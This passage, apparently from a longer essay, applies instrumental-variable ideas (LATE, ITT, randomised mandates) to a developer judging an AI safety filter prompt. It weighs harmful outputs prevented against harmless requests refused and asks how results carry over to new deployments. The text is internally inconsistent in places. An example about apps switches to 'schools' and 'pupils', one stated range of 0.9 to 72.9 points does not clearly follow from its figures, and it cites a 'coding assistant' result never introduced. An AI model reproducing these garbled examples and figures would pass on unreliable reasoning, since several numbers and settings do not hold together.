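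Imbens also explains why the range for the whole population can't replace the LATE. In his example, half of patients take a drug if offered it, and the drug's effect on survival among all patients could be anywhere from −25 to +25 percentage points. That range is compatible with the drug lowering survival by 12.5 points among those who take it, or raising it by 12.5. An official would be much more reluctant to give everyone the drug in the first case, so a report should include both the range and the LATE. (The probabilities in his footnote don't produce these results, but the claim is correct. It holds if, without the drug, 37.5% of the never-takers survive in the first case and 62.5% in the second.)

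The two sides disagree less about safety features than the tone of their exchange suggests. Deaton's criticism is fair if a developer runs a banner study because it's easy, then presents the LATE as the case for a mandate, but it has little force if the developer is deciding whether to keep the banner. A developer also has much more control than most economists over which effect it estimates. If it's considering a default, it can randomise the default.

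A small randomised mandate should satisfy both critics and defenders of the LATE. Heckman and Urzúa propose a full model of people's choices as an alternative to the LATE. This model can separate the groups if the instruments are strong enough to push people all the way into or out of each option. Imbens, who defends the LATE, calls instrumental-variable estimates "a distinct second best to randomized experiments".

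### Useful answers refused

A filter that refuses everything would look good if judged only by its LATE for harm. The developer should therefore also measure the filter's drawbacks in the same study, using the same lottery and first stage. One outcome to measure is whether a user has at least one harmless request refused.

Suppose 20.0% of unencouraged users in cluster A and 20.9% of encouraged users have a harmless request refused. The ITT is +0.9 points and the LATE is 0.9 / 0.10 = +9 points. Of the 3,000 compliers in the encouraged half, the filter spares 120 a harmful output and causes 270 to have a harmless request refused, or 2.25 people refused for each person spared. If there are no other harms or benefits, the prompt is worth keeping as long as sparing one person a harmful output outweighs 2.25 such refusals. How bad each outcome is depends on the app, and the lottery doesn't measure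 it.

The first stage cancels out of this ratio (0.9 / 0.4 is also 2.25), so errors in the adoption log don't affect it. The ratio is still sensitive to errors in judging refusals, which can be harder than spotting harmful answers because the judge has to decide whether the *request* was harmless.

The ratio for a mandate could be much worse. If the filter spared 3 in 100 never-takers a harmful output but refused harmless requests from 30 in 100, it would refuse ten people for each person it spared. If never-takers' refusal rate is also 20% without the filter, and the filter never makes a refusal less likely, a mandate would raise the overall refusal rate by anything from 0.9 to 72.9 points, so limits are little help here. A developer that wants to impose the filter on people who declined it should find out how many more of their harmless requests would be refused. A small randomised mandate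 would measure that increase and the benefit at the same time.

### A deployment with different users

Applying a result to a new app raises a similar problem, because the users there may respond differently even if they accept the same prompt. Imbens discusses California officials who are considering cutting class sizes by 10% and have studies from Tennessee, Israel and Connecticut. None of the studies measured what that cut would do in California. The Tennessee study has the most credible estimate because it is a randomised experiment, while the Connecticut study's setting is the most like California's. He would use all three, weighting each by how credible its estimate is and how similar its setting is to California's.

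With results from enough places, a researcher can model how the effect depends on local conditions. In the chat app and the tutoring service, the filter cut harm by 7 points among compliers who had asked about drugs or mental health and by 1 point among the others. If these effects are the same in a new app where 30% of compliers have asked about those topics, the LATE there is −2.8 points. The developer can estimate that share from a short pilot of the prompt, because adoption shows up within days while harmful outputs take months to accumulate. If 20% of users adopt the filter in the pilot and none adopt it without the prompt, the predicted ITT is −0.56 points.

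Imbens proposes testing such a model by using it to predict the result of an experiment that the researcher didn't use to build it. This model predicts more than twice the true effect for the coding assistant, so it would fail such a test, and the developer shouldn't rely on it for another workplace product.

A prediction for one new deployment is also much less certain than an average over old ones. Suppose the prompt's effects across schools have an average of −0.5 points and a standard deviation of 1 point. If the effects followed a bell curve, the 95% range for the next school would be −2.5 to +1.5, even if the developer knew both figures exactly. Studying more pupils in the same schools wouldn't narrow that range. Experiments in other kinds of school might, if the developer could learn from them what makes the effect larger or smaller. Imbens recommends choosing settings as different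 as possible from those already studied.
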